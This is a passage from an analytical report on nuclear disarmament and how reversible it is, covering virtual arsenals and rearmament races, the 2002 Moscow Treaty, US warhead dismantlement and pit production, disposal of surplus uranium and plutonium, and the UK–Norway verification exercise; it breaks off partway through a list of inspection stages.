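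Some advocates of disarmament reply that this uncertainty would deter cheating, since a cheater could never be sure its rival had no hidden weapons. Glaser answered that a state that feared its rival would not rely on the rival's doubts to keep it safe. He is probably right about how defence ministries would plan.

Schell proposed scattering the factories once rearmament began, to protect them from attack. But he also wanted intrusive inspections to check that nobody was using them before then. Perkovich and Acton point out that inspections would reveal where the factories were, so an enemy could destroy them before they were scattered, possibly without using nuclear weapons.

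Cheating is easier to detect early if a state has to restart a factory than if it only has to retrieve hidden plutonium. Schelling thought that only the fear of a whistle-blower could cast doubt on whether the material could be hidden successfully. Early warning could also start a race to rebuild. Perkovich and Acton imagine a government that begins rebuilding during a crisis just to show its resolve, which leads its rival to do the same.

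Schelling argued hardest against the premise that finishing first brings little advantage. He wrote that the winner of a race could use its first few weapons to strike the other side's rebuilding sites and demand surrender while it made more. It could also threaten to strike unless its rival let inspectors or saboteurs search the country and shut the work down, or it could try to kill the enemy's leaders. Each government would regard such actions as self-defence. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote, and the former nuclear powers would keep rebuilding plans and target lists on high alert. He also observed that no country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended.

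Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling's case rests on "the seemingly limitless power of nuclear weapons" and their supposedly irresistible appeal in a crisis. Schelling's own essay partly supports this reply. He counted some eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons, and that side never used them. A monopoly therefore doesn't always lead to an attack. But the nuclear-armed side in those wars was not usually facing an enemy that would soon have nuclear weapons, whereas the winner of Schelling's race would know that its monopoly was about to end.

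### A 30-day state and a 90-day state

Suppose two rivals have disarmed. The fast state needs 30 days to build its first usable weapon, and the slow state needs 90. Each would take 20 days to notice that the other had started and would then start at once.

| Who starts today | Fast state's first weapon | Slow state's first weapon | Days the fast state alone is armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Day 30 | Day 90 | 60 |
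| Fast state only, at first | Day 30 | Day 110 | 80 |
| Slow state only, at first | Day 50 | Day 90 | 40 |

The fast state finishes first in every case. The slow state would have to hide its work for more than 60 days to beat it. But starting first can shorten the time the slow state spends unarmed against an armed rival, so it may start a race it expects to lose.

The slow state's decision depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to the fast state starting today. This calculation assumes that the slow state only wants to minimise the number of days it is exposed. If it waits, it can expect 80*p* days of exposure. If it starts, it faces 60 days if the fast state is also starting and 40 if not, which averages 40 + 20*p*. Starting is better when 80*p* is greater than 40 + 20*p*, which is true when *p* is above two-thirds.

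That threshold is high, but it falls if cheating is harder to detect. For a detection delay of *d* days, up to 60, the threshold is 1 − *d*/60. If each side needs 45 days to notice cheating, the slow state should start rebuilding once it thinks there is a 25 percent chance that its rival is starting. With the original 20-day delay, the threshold also drops from 67 to 50 percent if the slow state expects its rival to start in a month instead of today, because the slow state would then get the full benefit of its head start.

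The fast state has less reason to rush, because it still finishes 40 days ahead even if it notices the slow state's start 20 days late. In a crisis, the slow state is therefore more likely to start prematurely. This assumes that it values a shorter exposure more than it fears provoking a race, which may not be true of a government that thinks the crisis will pass.

Better inspection would help. If each side could detect within five days that the other had started rebuilding, the threshold would rise to 92 percent. But the table assumes that the slow state gets to finish. Inspections would also reveal the location of its factories, so the fast state could destroy them on day 30, before the slow state finished on day 90.

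Dispersing the slow state's workshops and material would make such an attack less likely to succeed. The fast state would then have to expect retaliation after day 90, which would make threats before that day riskier. But moving workers and plutonium during a crisis would look much like starting to rebuild. Dispersing them in advance would avoid this but create more sites to guard and inspect.

If both states needed 90 days, an undetected start would give a lead of 20 days instead of the 80 that the fast state could have had. However, either state could now finish first by hiding its start for any length of time. Glaser added that slow production reduces the value of a head start. A 20-day lead gives 20 weapons to a state that can make one a day, but less than one to a state that makes one a month.

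Schelling suggested that the two sides could stop the race after it had begun by making a crash "rearmament agreement", under which both would build small deterrent forces while the disarmament inspectors watched. In this example, the fast state would have to wait for the slow one, and it would have little reason to wait unless it expected the slow state's factories to survive an attack.

### Whether a few weapons would be safer than none

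Glaser concluded that the main barrier to zero is political. States would disarm only if they trusted each other deeply, and by then they would be in so little danger of nuclear war that disarming would hardly make them safer and might even strain their relations. When a state has weapons that can survive an attack, it can ignore a small dispute or a little cheating, but at zero it would have to worry about both. He preferred small arsenals, from tens of warheads to a couple of hundred for the United States. Perkovich and Acton report that Michael Quinlan, a British defence expert, similarly thought a few states with modest arsenals would be more stable than virtual arsenals alone.

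In *The Power of Abolition* (2009), Schell objected to judging disarmament only by its obstacles. He argued that the dangers of a disarmed world must be weighed against those of a world in which nuclear weapons remain and spread. He thought a disarmed world would be "incomparably safer", though not free of danger. He also conceded that if a great power such as Russia broke the agreement, nobody could stop it except by rearming, the idea from which his 1984 plan started.

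This reply has become stronger since Schelling wrote. He compared zero with a "nuclear quiet" in which he expected no arms race and saw good prospects for further American and Russian cuts. New START has since expired without a replacement, so the alternative to zero now looks less quiet. But the same change makes Schell's plan harder to carry out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the aversion to disarmament partly to fear that one nuclear power will try to remove or control another's government. States with that fear would probably start early in the race described above.

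### Who would be allowed to keep the means to rebuild

Virtual arsenals could also encourage other countries to acquire the same capacity. If the former nuclear powers kept bomb factories on standby and no other state could, the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states would continue in a new form. Perkovich and Acton note that many states want disarmament partly to reduce US power to intervene abroad, or to make Russia and China less assertive. A plan to preserve some of the deterrent value of nuclear weapons would disappoint states with these aims.

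Allowing every state a standby arsenal would be fairer but harder to keep stable. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, while 20 standby states would form 190. Most pairs would not be rivals, but each pair of rivals would have its own gap in rebuilding times, and a country that shortened its rebuilding time to match one neighbour could alarm another.

Perkovich and Acton, in *What's Next?* (2009), report the American political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that abolition may require international control of the fuel cycle, meaning the plants that enrich uranium and separate plutonium. Without it, he thought, the risk of proliferation would lead states to keep weapons or the means to rebuild them quickly. Such control would make it harder for states without standby arsenals to acquire them, but it would not equalise existing ones unless the former nuclear powers also gave up their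 stocks of weapons material.

If the United States disarmed completely, its allies might build their own nuclear weapons. Perkovich and Acton think a US ability to rearm within weeks might reassure those allies, but they are less sure that an ability to rearm within months would. Schell expected that once the great powers had staked their own safety on abolition, they would unite against any country that held out. Glaser agreed that they would have more reason to use force against a cheater than they do now, but warned that they might notice the cheating too late or fail to act together.

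### How this differs from irreversible disarmament

Schell agrees with the defenders of irreversibility that states should take their warheads apart. His plan therefore goes further than the American hedge, but it would still fall near the end of the VERTIC scale where rearming is easiest.

Article 4 of the TPNW would not let a state keep bomb factories on standby, and Schell's plan would require societies to keep funding the system that Ritchie wants them to dismantle. Perkovich and Acton accept that disarmament that preserved the ability to rebuild would "hardly be irreversible".

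Their answer is to treat virtual arsenals as a temporary step, like a cut from thousands of warheads to hundreds. They want governments to study which rebuilding capabilities they could tolerate in one another, and how to verify that nobody was making real weapons. Schell also wanted states to keep taking steps "below zero" after eliminating the last weapon, although he thought they could never entirely remove the capacity to rebuild.

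Part of that capacity would disappear on its own. Perkovich and Acton cite research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on "tacit" knowledge, the skills that people learn only by doing the work. Even with computer-controlled tools, making some warhead components takes highly skilled machinists. If they died without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent their skills. Weapons laboratories already worry about recruiting and keeping staff, and it would probably be harder to interest people in a career of practising for work they were never supposed to do.

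Defenders of irreversibility see this loss of skill as progress, but it is a serious problem for a state that relies on a virtual arsenal. Rebuilding would take longer, and the state might not find out how much longer until it tried.

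## Whether a cut counts if the warheads survive

American planners count moving a warhead from a missile into storage as a genuine reduction, but most NPT members do not. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 is a good test of this disagreement. The United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed long-range warheads by nearly two-thirds, but made no promises about what would happen to the warheads they removed. The US government has since declassified enough figures to show what it did with the warheads it removed.

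### The plan from Helsinki

Five years earlier, the two governments had wanted something stricter. In Helsinki in March 1997, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a START III treaty. Their *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997) set a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads each by the end of 2007, which the Arms Control Association put at 1,000 below START II. It also called for openness about warhead inventories and for the "destruction of strategic nuclear warheads". One stated purpose was the "prevention of a rapid increase in the number of warheads", which meant stopping either side from uploading its reserve.

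Washington wanted the commitment partly because the administration and Congress worried about how little they knew of Russia's stockpile, according to an official American account published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Officials had not yet decided what to propose, according to the same account. Negotiations were supposed to start once START II came into force, which it never did, so nobody had to settle what "destruction" meant or how an inspector would confirm it.

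### Five short articles

Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* reprints the text, which has only five articles:

- Article I requires each side to reduce its "strategic nuclear warheads" to no more than 1,700 to 2,200 by 31 December 2012, and lets each decide how to divide them among its forces.
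- Article II notes that START I remains in force.
- Article III creates a commission that must meet at least twice a year.
- Article IV covers ratification, keeps the treaty in force until 31 December 2012, and lets either side leave on three months' notice without giving a reason.
- Article V provides for registration with the United Nations.

The treaty never defines a strategic nuclear warhead. Article I refers instead to statements the two presidents made in late 2001. Bush had spoken of "operationally deployed" warheads, and Putin had not explained how Russia would count, so each side could use its own method. Putin had also asked for the cuts to be irreversible and verifiable, but the treaty included neither requirement. The counting method made a large difference. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the force the United States planned to keep would have come to nearly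 4,000 warheads if it had counted everything its submarines and bombers could carry.

The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own, and those under START I were a poor substitute. When Russian inspectors looked at a Trident missile, the US Navy covered its warheads with a shield that had eight spaces, one for each warhead the missile was allowed. The inspectors could confirm that the missile carried no more than eight warheads, but they couldn't see whether any spaces were empty. START I was also due to expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. Press reports said American intelligence agencies believed Russia could deploy a few hundred warheads above the limit without detection.

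The limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired. The treaty set no interim targets, so until then either side could raise or lower its numbers as it liked, subject to START I while that lasted. A government that met the limit could legally have begun putting warheads back the next day.

The Moscow Treaty's only limit never took effect because New START replaced the treaty on 5 February 2011, nearly two years before the deadline.

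### Why Washington would not promise to destroy warheads

Russia entered the talks in January 2002 asking for a treaty much like START I, but one that also required both sides to eliminate the warheads they removed. By mid-March its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had accepted that warheads could be "stored or shelved" for a time. Russia then reportedly tried to get the same result through the counting rules. If the treaty counted every missile as carrying its maximum number of warheads, the two sides could lower the count only by destroying missiles, which would leave no missiles to put the stored warheads back on.

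The Bush administration refused this too. It did not want to pay for destroying launchers, or to remove the launch tubes from four Trident submarines that the Navy was converting to carry conventional missiles. Those submarines alone could have carried nearly 800 nuclear warheads.

The main reason was the "responsive force", as the administration now called its reserve. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, defended it in written testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002). His main argument was that the United States was not producing warheads. Having to destroy the removed warheads would have left very little for the responsive force. During the talks, American negotiators proposed a right to exceed the limit temporarily without leaving the treaty. They dropped the idea once the treaty had no interim limits.

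The administration also didn't think it needed anything from Russia in return. Bush had chosen his number on the Pentagon's advice and had told Putin that the United States would cut to that number whether or not Russia followed. He thought a handshake would be enough, but Putin wanted a document that would bind Bush's successors, and Senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms insisted that the administration submit it to the Senate as a treaty.

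Powell told the senators that, contrary to press reports, Russia had never proposed a system for verifying the elimination of warheads. This is consistent with the Russian demands described above, since Russia could have asked for elimination without offering inspections to confirm it. Russia later refused even to let its bomber weapons be counted.

### Biden, Moscow and the NPT members

Powell usually defended the Moscow Treaty by saying that no earlier arms treaty had required anyone to destroy warheads. Biden, who chaired the committee, replied that earlier treaties had required countries to destroy what carried them. Crews blew up silos, cut the wings off bombers and took submarines apart, so a spare warhead had nothing to carry it. Under the Moscow Treaty, a country could keep the warhead and the missile and put them back together. Biden overstated the contrast a little, because START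 I allowed some downloading (removing warheads from missiles that stay in service), but he was right that the precedent supported Powell less than it seemed to.

Senator Richard Lugar, who supported the Moscow Treaty, unintentionally illustrated Biden's point. He had recently watched the demolition of a missile silo at Kartaly in Russia. When he testified about how it had affected him, the pieces were still lying on the ground, because START I required Russia to leave them where American satellites could see them. The Moscow Treaty did not require either side to destroy anything.

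Both senators also worried that terrorists might get hold of the warheads Russia removed from its missiles. Lugar was confident about American storage but not about Russian storage, and he wanted the United States to keep paying for better security in Russia. This risk is a separate reason to destroy warheads, and it would apply even if nobody intended to put them back on missiles.

Russian critics complained about return potential because they expected Russia to scrap missiles it couldn't afford to keep, while the United States kept both its missiles and its spare warheads. General Yuri Baluyevsky, the deputy chief of the Russian general staff, said after the signing that the issue of stored warheads was unresolved and that the treaty's new commission could take it up, but the commission never did. Russian officials nevertheless called the treaty a success because they had obtained a legally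 binding agreement from a US administration that did not want one.

The Moscow Treaty came only two years after all NPT members had agreed to apply irreversibility to nuclear arms reductions. Powell described it as significant progress under Article VI. The Non-Aligned states later complained that lower deployments cannot substitute for irreversible cuts. That complaint fits the treaty almost exactly, because either government could have done everything it promised without doing anything irreversible.

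### The case for a simple treaty

The treaty's defenders emphasised speed. The two sides took about four months to negotiate it, whereas Russia's parliament had taken seven years to approve START II. Lugar said an agreement that tried to settle warhead destruction, shorter-range weapons and everything else would have been "crushed under its weight". Powell thought accounting for warheads and destroying them was too complex a problem to solve quickly, and noted that much longer negotiations had failed to solve it.

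Officials disagreed about whether verification had been possible. Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council pointed this out in testimony published by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, as saying that "there simply isn't any way on Earth to verify" what Russia did with all its warheads. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the same committee that "we pushed hard on a verification regime" without success. They may have meant different things. Tracking every warhead a country owns is far harder than counting those on its missiles. The easier task was later done under New START, so the administration could have had more verification than it got.

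Powell's best argument was his prediction that many of the stored warheads would be destroyed, while some would become spares and some would form "some little hedge". He said they were expensive to look after, so neither government had a reason to keep ones it didn't need. He also expected Congress to press for their destruction.

Charles Curtis of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group, testified in favour of ratification but called the treaty's substance "admittedly sparse". The Senate approved it 95 to 0 in March 2003. Several senators proposed amendments to the resolution of approval, and all failed, but the Senate did require the president to report every year on both countries' progress. Russia's parliament approved the treaty in May, and it came into force on 1 June.

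### What happened to the American warheads

These are the official figures from NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). They leave out retired warheads.

| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Stockpile at year's end | Dismantled during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 10,526 | 144 |
| 2002 | 10,457 | 344 |
| 2003 | 10,027 | 222 |
| 2004 | 8,570 | 206 |
| 2005 | 8,360 | 280 |
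| 2006 | 7,853 | 253 |
| 2007 | 5,709 | 545 |
| 2008 | 5,273 | 648 |
| 2009 | 5,113 | 356 |
| 2010 | 5,066 | 352 |
| 2011 | 4,897 | 305 |
| 2012 | 4,881 | 308 |

Two decisions by the Bush administration cut the stockpile by 54 percent in eleven years, although the treaty put no limit on it. In June 2004 the NNSA announced that the United States would cut its 2001 stockpile "nearly in half" by 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that the country reached this goal in December 2007, five years early. The White House then announced a further cut of about 15 percent. A cut of that size from the 2007 total would leave about 4,850 warheads, very close to the actual figure for 2012.

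At first, much of the reduction only reclassified warheads as retired. In 2007 the stockpile shrank by 2,144 warheads, but workers dismantled only 545. Over the eleven years after September 2001, it shrank by 5,645 while they dismantled 3,819, which implies that the queue of intact retired warheads grew by about 1,800. The U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014) still described "several thousand" warheads as awaiting dismantlement. Dismantlement did speed up, from an average of 240 warheads a year between 2003 and 2006 to about 420 a year between 2007 and 2012.

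Powell's prediction was mostly right. The government got rid of thousands of warheads that no treaty obliged it to destroy, but he was wrong about the "little" hedge. In mid-2009 the United States reported 2,126 operationally deployed strategic warheads, and its stockpile that September was 5,113. The treaty's count left out nearly 3,000 warheads, including spares and shorter-range weapons.

The next few years also suggest that a stricter treaty doesn't always cut the stockpile faster. The Obama administration negotiated New START, which had proper counting rules and inspections, yet FAS's *US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Number Declassified* calculates that the stockpile fell by only 309 warheads between 2009 and 2013. The comparison is slightly unfair, because New START's limits did not apply until 2018, and by then the stockpile had fallen by another 1,019. But New START did not limit the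 stockpile either, and under both treaties each president decided how many warheads to keep.

### What Russia got from the cut

For Russia, an American decision to retire warheads was worth much less than a promise to destroy them. The United States announced in 2004 that it would cut its stockpile nearly in half, but it kept the stockpile's size secret until May 2010. Russian planners could estimate the number but had no right to check it, and they had no way to tell a warhead bound for dismantlement at Pantex from one that might return to a missile.

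Russia also had no legal claim to the reductions. If a later U.S. president had cancelled the retirements and kept the warheads in reserve, Russia could not have accused the United States of breaking the treaty. The United States had no legal claim to Russia's reductions either, and no right to know how many warheads Russia had removed, where they were, or whether it had destroyed any.

Powell had told the Senate that the treaty would probably give Washington a better view of what Russia was doing. But the promised talks on openness did not take place until 2006, when the two governments began to discuss a replacement for START I. The treaty's commission rarely met, partly because the treaty's few rules left little to discuss. Inspections stopped when START I expired in December 2009 and did not resume until New START came into force fourteen months later.

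This record weakens the argument from speed. Powell himself said that the United States was going to make its cuts anyway, so a longer negotiation need not have delayed them, although governments sometimes keep weapons as bargaining chips while they talk. Longer talks might have produced a duty to destroy warheads, or they might have failed, as the Helsinki plan did. By 2012 the United States had dismantled thousands of warheads without such a duty, but Russia had still had to plan for the possibility that they would be returned to service.

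## What happens to plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads

Dismantling a warhead doesn't destroy its plutonium or uranium, so how hard the step is to reverse depends on where those materials go next.

At Pantex, workers first remove the outer case and the electronics. They then lift out the second stage, a sealed metal can called a "canned subassembly". Next they separate the pit from the conventional explosive around it, which is the most dangerous step. For warheads with more sensitive explosive, they do this in round concrete cells with several metres of gravel overhead. If the explosive went off, the gravel would fall in and trap most of the plutonium.

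The pit stays at Pantex, where workers put it in a steel container and store it in a bunker. Its plutonium is sealed inside another metal, so the pit needs little care. The same site has the cells where workers could build it into a warhead again.

Public figures for stored pits are vague. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Plutonium Pit Production Fact Sheet* (2026) lists up to 15,000 "excess" pits and 5,000 in a "strategic reserve", but doesn't date the count. Their total, 20,000, is also the most that the Department of Energy has allowed Pantex to store since 1997, so it may be the storage limit rather than a count of pits.

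A rough calculation suggests that Pantex holds fewer than 20,000 pits. Outside experts often assume about 4 kilograms of plutonium per warhead. At that rate, 20,000 stored pits and the pits in 5,042 intact warheads would contain about 100 tonnes. The Congressional Research Service puts American plutonium production during the Cold War at 103.4 tonnes, and some of that went into nuclear tests, research and waste. The figure of 20,000 could still be right if the average pit contains less than 4 kilograms of plutonium.

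If the 5,000 figure is right, the strategic reserve of pits is larger than the military stockpile of 3,700 warheads. The reserve also falls outside the 1994 definition of irreversibility, because the government has not declared those pits excess.

Second stages go to Y-12, which stores some whole for possible reuse and takes others apart for their uranium. Much of that uranium stays highly enriched because American submarines and aircraft carriers run on it. In 2005 the government withdrew 200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons use but set aside 160 tonnes for naval reactors. Until that uranium goes into a reactor, a later government could take it back for weapons.

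Few warheads are now being dismantled. The latest annual figure in the survey by Kristensen and colleagues is 69, for 2023. Pantex exceeded its dismantlement goals for fiscal 2023 and added staff to meet its commitments for 2024, so the low number seems to reflect how little dismantlement the government planned. The plant's assembly and refurbishment work presumably competes with dismantlement for trained workers and space.

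### Old pits in new bombs

A pit is easiest to reuse in a new version of the weapon it came from. The NNSA did this with the B61-12 and B61-13 bombs, so neither had to wait for a pit factory. Berliner Zeitung's *Neue US-Atombombe* reports that Pantex completed the first B61-13 in May 2025, less than two years after the Pentagon announced the bomb. By September 2026, Y-12 had finished all the second-stage assemblies for the planned series, about seven months early. Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, attributed the speed mainly to designs and production methods carried over from the B61-12.

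Before a pit goes back into a weapon, technicians have to requalify it. They clean, weigh and measure it, X-ray it for cracks, and check that its outer shell doesn't leak. The design laboratories must then show, without a nuclear test, that the pit will work with the explosives and other parts around it. This gets harder the more the new design differs from the one the laboratories originally tested.

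The W87-1, a warhead for the new Sentinel land-based missile, needs new pits. It will replace the W78, and the NNSA wants it to use an explosive that is harder to set off by accident than the W78's. The NNSA chose a pit like the W87's to go with that explosive, but the United States made too few W87s to supply the new programme with old pits.

Critics doubt that the W87-1 is necessary. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that the United States can maintain its land-based force without new warheads unless it wants to put more warheads on its missiles. The government's plan partly supports this argument, since Sentinel will first carry a modified version of the existing W87. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *It's Time to Rethink US Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing*, the NNSA responds that reuse of nuclear components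 is reaching its limit. The latest independent review found that plutonium is ageing slowly, so for now that limit probably depends more on the designs officials want than on the condition of the old pits.

### New pits in 2026

The United States has made very few plutonium pits since the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed in 1989. Los Alamos National Laboratory made 31 for the W88 between 2007 and 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. In 2018 the NNSA planned to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 a year at the Savannah River Site, and Congress wrote the total of 80 into law.

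Los Alamos completed the first production pit for the W87-1 in October 2024. The law required at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the laboratory had met the requirement, an NNSA spokesman said the answer was classified. The agency's head still gave no count of pits produced in August 2026, according to a news report republished by the Los Alamos Study Group.

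The Savannah River plant is years behind schedule. The NNSA authorised full construction of the main building on 15 October 2026, as Defense Daily's *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility* reports, and the work should finish by 2035. That building alone has a budget of $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). Under a court settlement, the plant can't process nuclear material until the NNSA completes an environmental review, due in 2027. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that as of April 2026 the NNSA had no estimate of the whole programme's cost that met GAO's standards.

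The NNSA is nevertheless considering making more plutonium pits. An agency memo reported in February suggested 60 a year at Los Alamos, and the draft environmental review studied a maximum of 80 a year there and 125 at Savannah River, according to another article on the Los Alamos Study Group website. The two maximums add up to 205 pits a year.

The original target of 80 pits a year came from dividing 4,000 pits by 50 years, according to Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production*. It was designed to replace the whole stockpile slowly, not to respond to a crisis, although the NNSA has also called new pits "a hedge", according to Defense Daily's *DoE, DoD, 'Sorting Out' Plutonium Pit Needs*.

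The table compares the two rates with two purposes that stored warheads now serve: replacing the 700 faulty W76s in the earlier example and matching the present reserve. It assumes the factories make nothing else and the other warhead parts are available.

| Pits made per year | Years to make 700 | Years to make 1,930 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9 | 24 |
| 205 | 3.5 | 9.5 |

Producing 80 pits a year is too slow to replace stored warheads as insurance. Producing 205 a year could replace part of the technical hedge, but the United States is unlikely to reach that rate before the mid-2030s. Until then, old pits are the only large supply, so officials who want a fallback have a good reason to keep some.

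The United States has reason to keep some of its retired pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, but less reason to keep all of them. It no longer makes plutonium, so Los Alamos gets the metal for new pits by melting down and purifying old ones. But at 4 kilograms each, 4,000 new pits would need only about 16 tonnes, and the pits they replaced would yield roughly the same amount.

The United States is also restoring its uranium work. In November 2026, the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that the country could again make a specialised weapons alloy at Y-12. Restoring such processes makes it safer to give up old parts but also makes disarmament easier to reverse.

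### Russian uranium in American power stations

Russia has put more weapons material beyond easy reuse than any other country. Under an agreement signed in 1993, it diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it to the United States as fuel for nuclear power stations. The last shipment arrived in 2013. For much of that time the fuel supplied up to a tenth of American electricity.

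Officials often describe the 500 tonnes as 20,000 warheads, but that number comes from assuming 25 kilograms per warhead, not from observing Russia dismantle them. The 500 tonnes is nearly half of the 1,045 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that the United States produced during the Cold War.

Uranium is easy to dilute because it comes in two main forms, or isotopes: uranium-235, which sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and uranium-238, which does not. Weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, while most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 percent. Mixing one kilogram of weapons uranium with 28 kilograms at 1.5 percent produces 29 kilograms at about 4.5 percent, which is ordinary reactor fuel and useless for a bomb. Separating the isotopes again takes an enrichment plant, because they are chemically almost identical.

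Russia has the world's largest enrichment industry, so it could have reversed the dilution. Standard enrichment formulas suggest that returning the fuel to 90 percent enrichment would take between a quarter and a third of the work of starting from natural uranium. The sale made the step hard to undo because the uranium left Russia and American power companies used it in their reactors.

It also helped that Russia badly needed the income in the 1990s and that existing reactors could use the fuel. However, the deal covered only uranium that Russia was willing to sell, and Russia kept several hundred tonnes more.

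The United States also dilutes some of its own weapons uranium. NNSA facilities melt it together with low-enriched uranium to make fuel for advanced reactors, according to *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium* (Nilsen, 2026).

### Why plutonium is harder

Plutonium has no equivalent of uranium-238. Almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes that a reactor produces can be used in a nuclear explosive, though some make a weapon harder to design. Mixing plutonium with uranium or another material helps only until someone separates them. Because plutonium is a different element, chemical processing can do this without an enrichment plant.

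Governments have therefore considered three main ways to dispose of it:

- Make it into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium, and use it in a reactor. This consumes part of the plutonium and leaves the rest in spent fuel, which is so radioactive that workers need remote equipment to handle it.
- Seal it in glass or ceramic together with radioactive waste, which protects it in a similar way.
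- Dilute it with other materials and bury it deep underground. The plutonium remains suitable for weapons, but a government that wanted it back would have to reopen the burial site and process a great deal of material, which would be slow and hard to hide.

The United States has tried the first and the third. In 2007 it began building a plant at Savannah River to turn plutonium from weapons into mixed-oxide reactor fuel, but it cancelled the project in 2018 after costs rose far beyond the original estimate. The NNSA is now converting the unfinished building into a factory that will make plutonium pits for warheads.

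The US government switched to diluting the plutonium and burying it in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a New Mexico salt bed. The switch was one reason for the failure of a US-Russian agreement to dispose of 34 tonnes each. Russia objected that the United States could recover diluted plutonium, and it suspended the agreement in 2016.

### The offer to reactor companies

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting and burying surplus plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer the material as fuel for advanced reactors. The United States had more than 50 tonnes of surplus plutonium (Clarke, *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*, 2026). An internal memo that July recommended giving 25 tonnes to industry (E&E News, *DOE chooses companies for possible use of plutonium to fuel nuclear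 reactors*). In October the department formally offered about 19.7 tonnes, as oxide and metal (Nuclear News, *Surplus plutonium for power reactor fuel*, 2025). That is enough for almost 5,000 warheads at 4 kilograms each.

The Department of Energy (2026) chose five companies (Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear) and began negotiating with them on 27 May 2026. The companies would pay to build, run and eventually close the plants that process the plutonium. In November the department also awarded up to $50 million to eight research projects on fuels made from plutonium and similar elements, according to World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026).

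Supporters present the plan as disposal that pays for itself. Oklo's chief executive calls plutonium a "bridge fuel" that could get reactors running before the country can enrich enough uranium for them. SHINE Technologies' *SHINE Selected for Advanced Negotiations for U.S. Department of Energy Surplus Plutonium* (2026) adds that the process would make the plutonium less usable in weapons.

Three Democratic members of Congress, Ed Markey, Don Beyer and John Garamendi, objected that terrorists or hostile states might get hold of the plutonium. They also argued that the United States can't discourage other countries from using plutonium as fuel while using it itself. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, warned that the policy could encourage states without nuclear weapons to develop technology useful for making them.

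Cost may be the bigger obstacle. In The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. seeks to give weapons-grade plutonium to startups for fuel*, Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that countries had tried this before and concluded that plutonium was a liability they needed to dispose of permanently. The Russian uranium went into existing reactors. *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) points out that the United States has no mixed-oxide reactors for plutonium, and the five companies' plans depend on new reactors or new fuel plants.

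If the plan works, it could make the cuts harder to reverse than burial would, because reactors would consume some of the plutonium and leave the rest in highly radioactive fuel. But the plutonium would be riskier before it became fuel. SHINE, for example, proposes to remove americium, a radioactive decay product that builds up in stored plutonium, and purify what remains. Until a company blended that plutonium into fuel, it would be purer and easier to use in a weapon than when it left storage. If the companies fail to build their plants, the plutonium will stay in storage longer.

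## Whether irreversibility can be verified

A government that claims to have destroyed warheads and disposed of their plutonium has to convince other governments that it did. Inspectors would need to confirm that workers had taken apart real warheads, and then make sure, perhaps for decades, that the plutonium and uranium did not go back into weapons. They would also have to check whether the country had hidden other warheads or started to build new ones. This last task is by far the hardest, because inspectors would be looking for weapons and work that nobody has declared.

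### Following a warhead through dismantlement

Inspectors can't watch workers take a warhead apart, because the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire the bomb and no government wants to reveal its designs, even to another nuclear power. Inspectors therefore need a "chain of custody", an unbroken record showing that the material leaving the dismantlement building is the same material that entered it.

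In 2007 Britain and Norway began working out how to verify the dismantling of warheads, the first time that a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had studied the problem together. Their 2010 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*, describes their main exercise, held in Norway in June 2009. The fictional nuclear state of Torland had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania came to follow one of them. The two countries swapped roles to avoid leaking real secrets, with Norwegians playing the nuclear hosts. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium.

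The inspection had five main stages:

1. The inspectors swept the dismantlement building with gamma and neutron detectors to check that Torland had not hidden any radioactive material there.
2. Torland's staff put seals inside the building while the inspectors supervised. Each seal carried glitter set in glue, and the inspectors photographed its random pattern so that they could tell if somebody replaced it.
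3. The bomb arrived in a closed container, and a detector confirmed that the container held the declared material.
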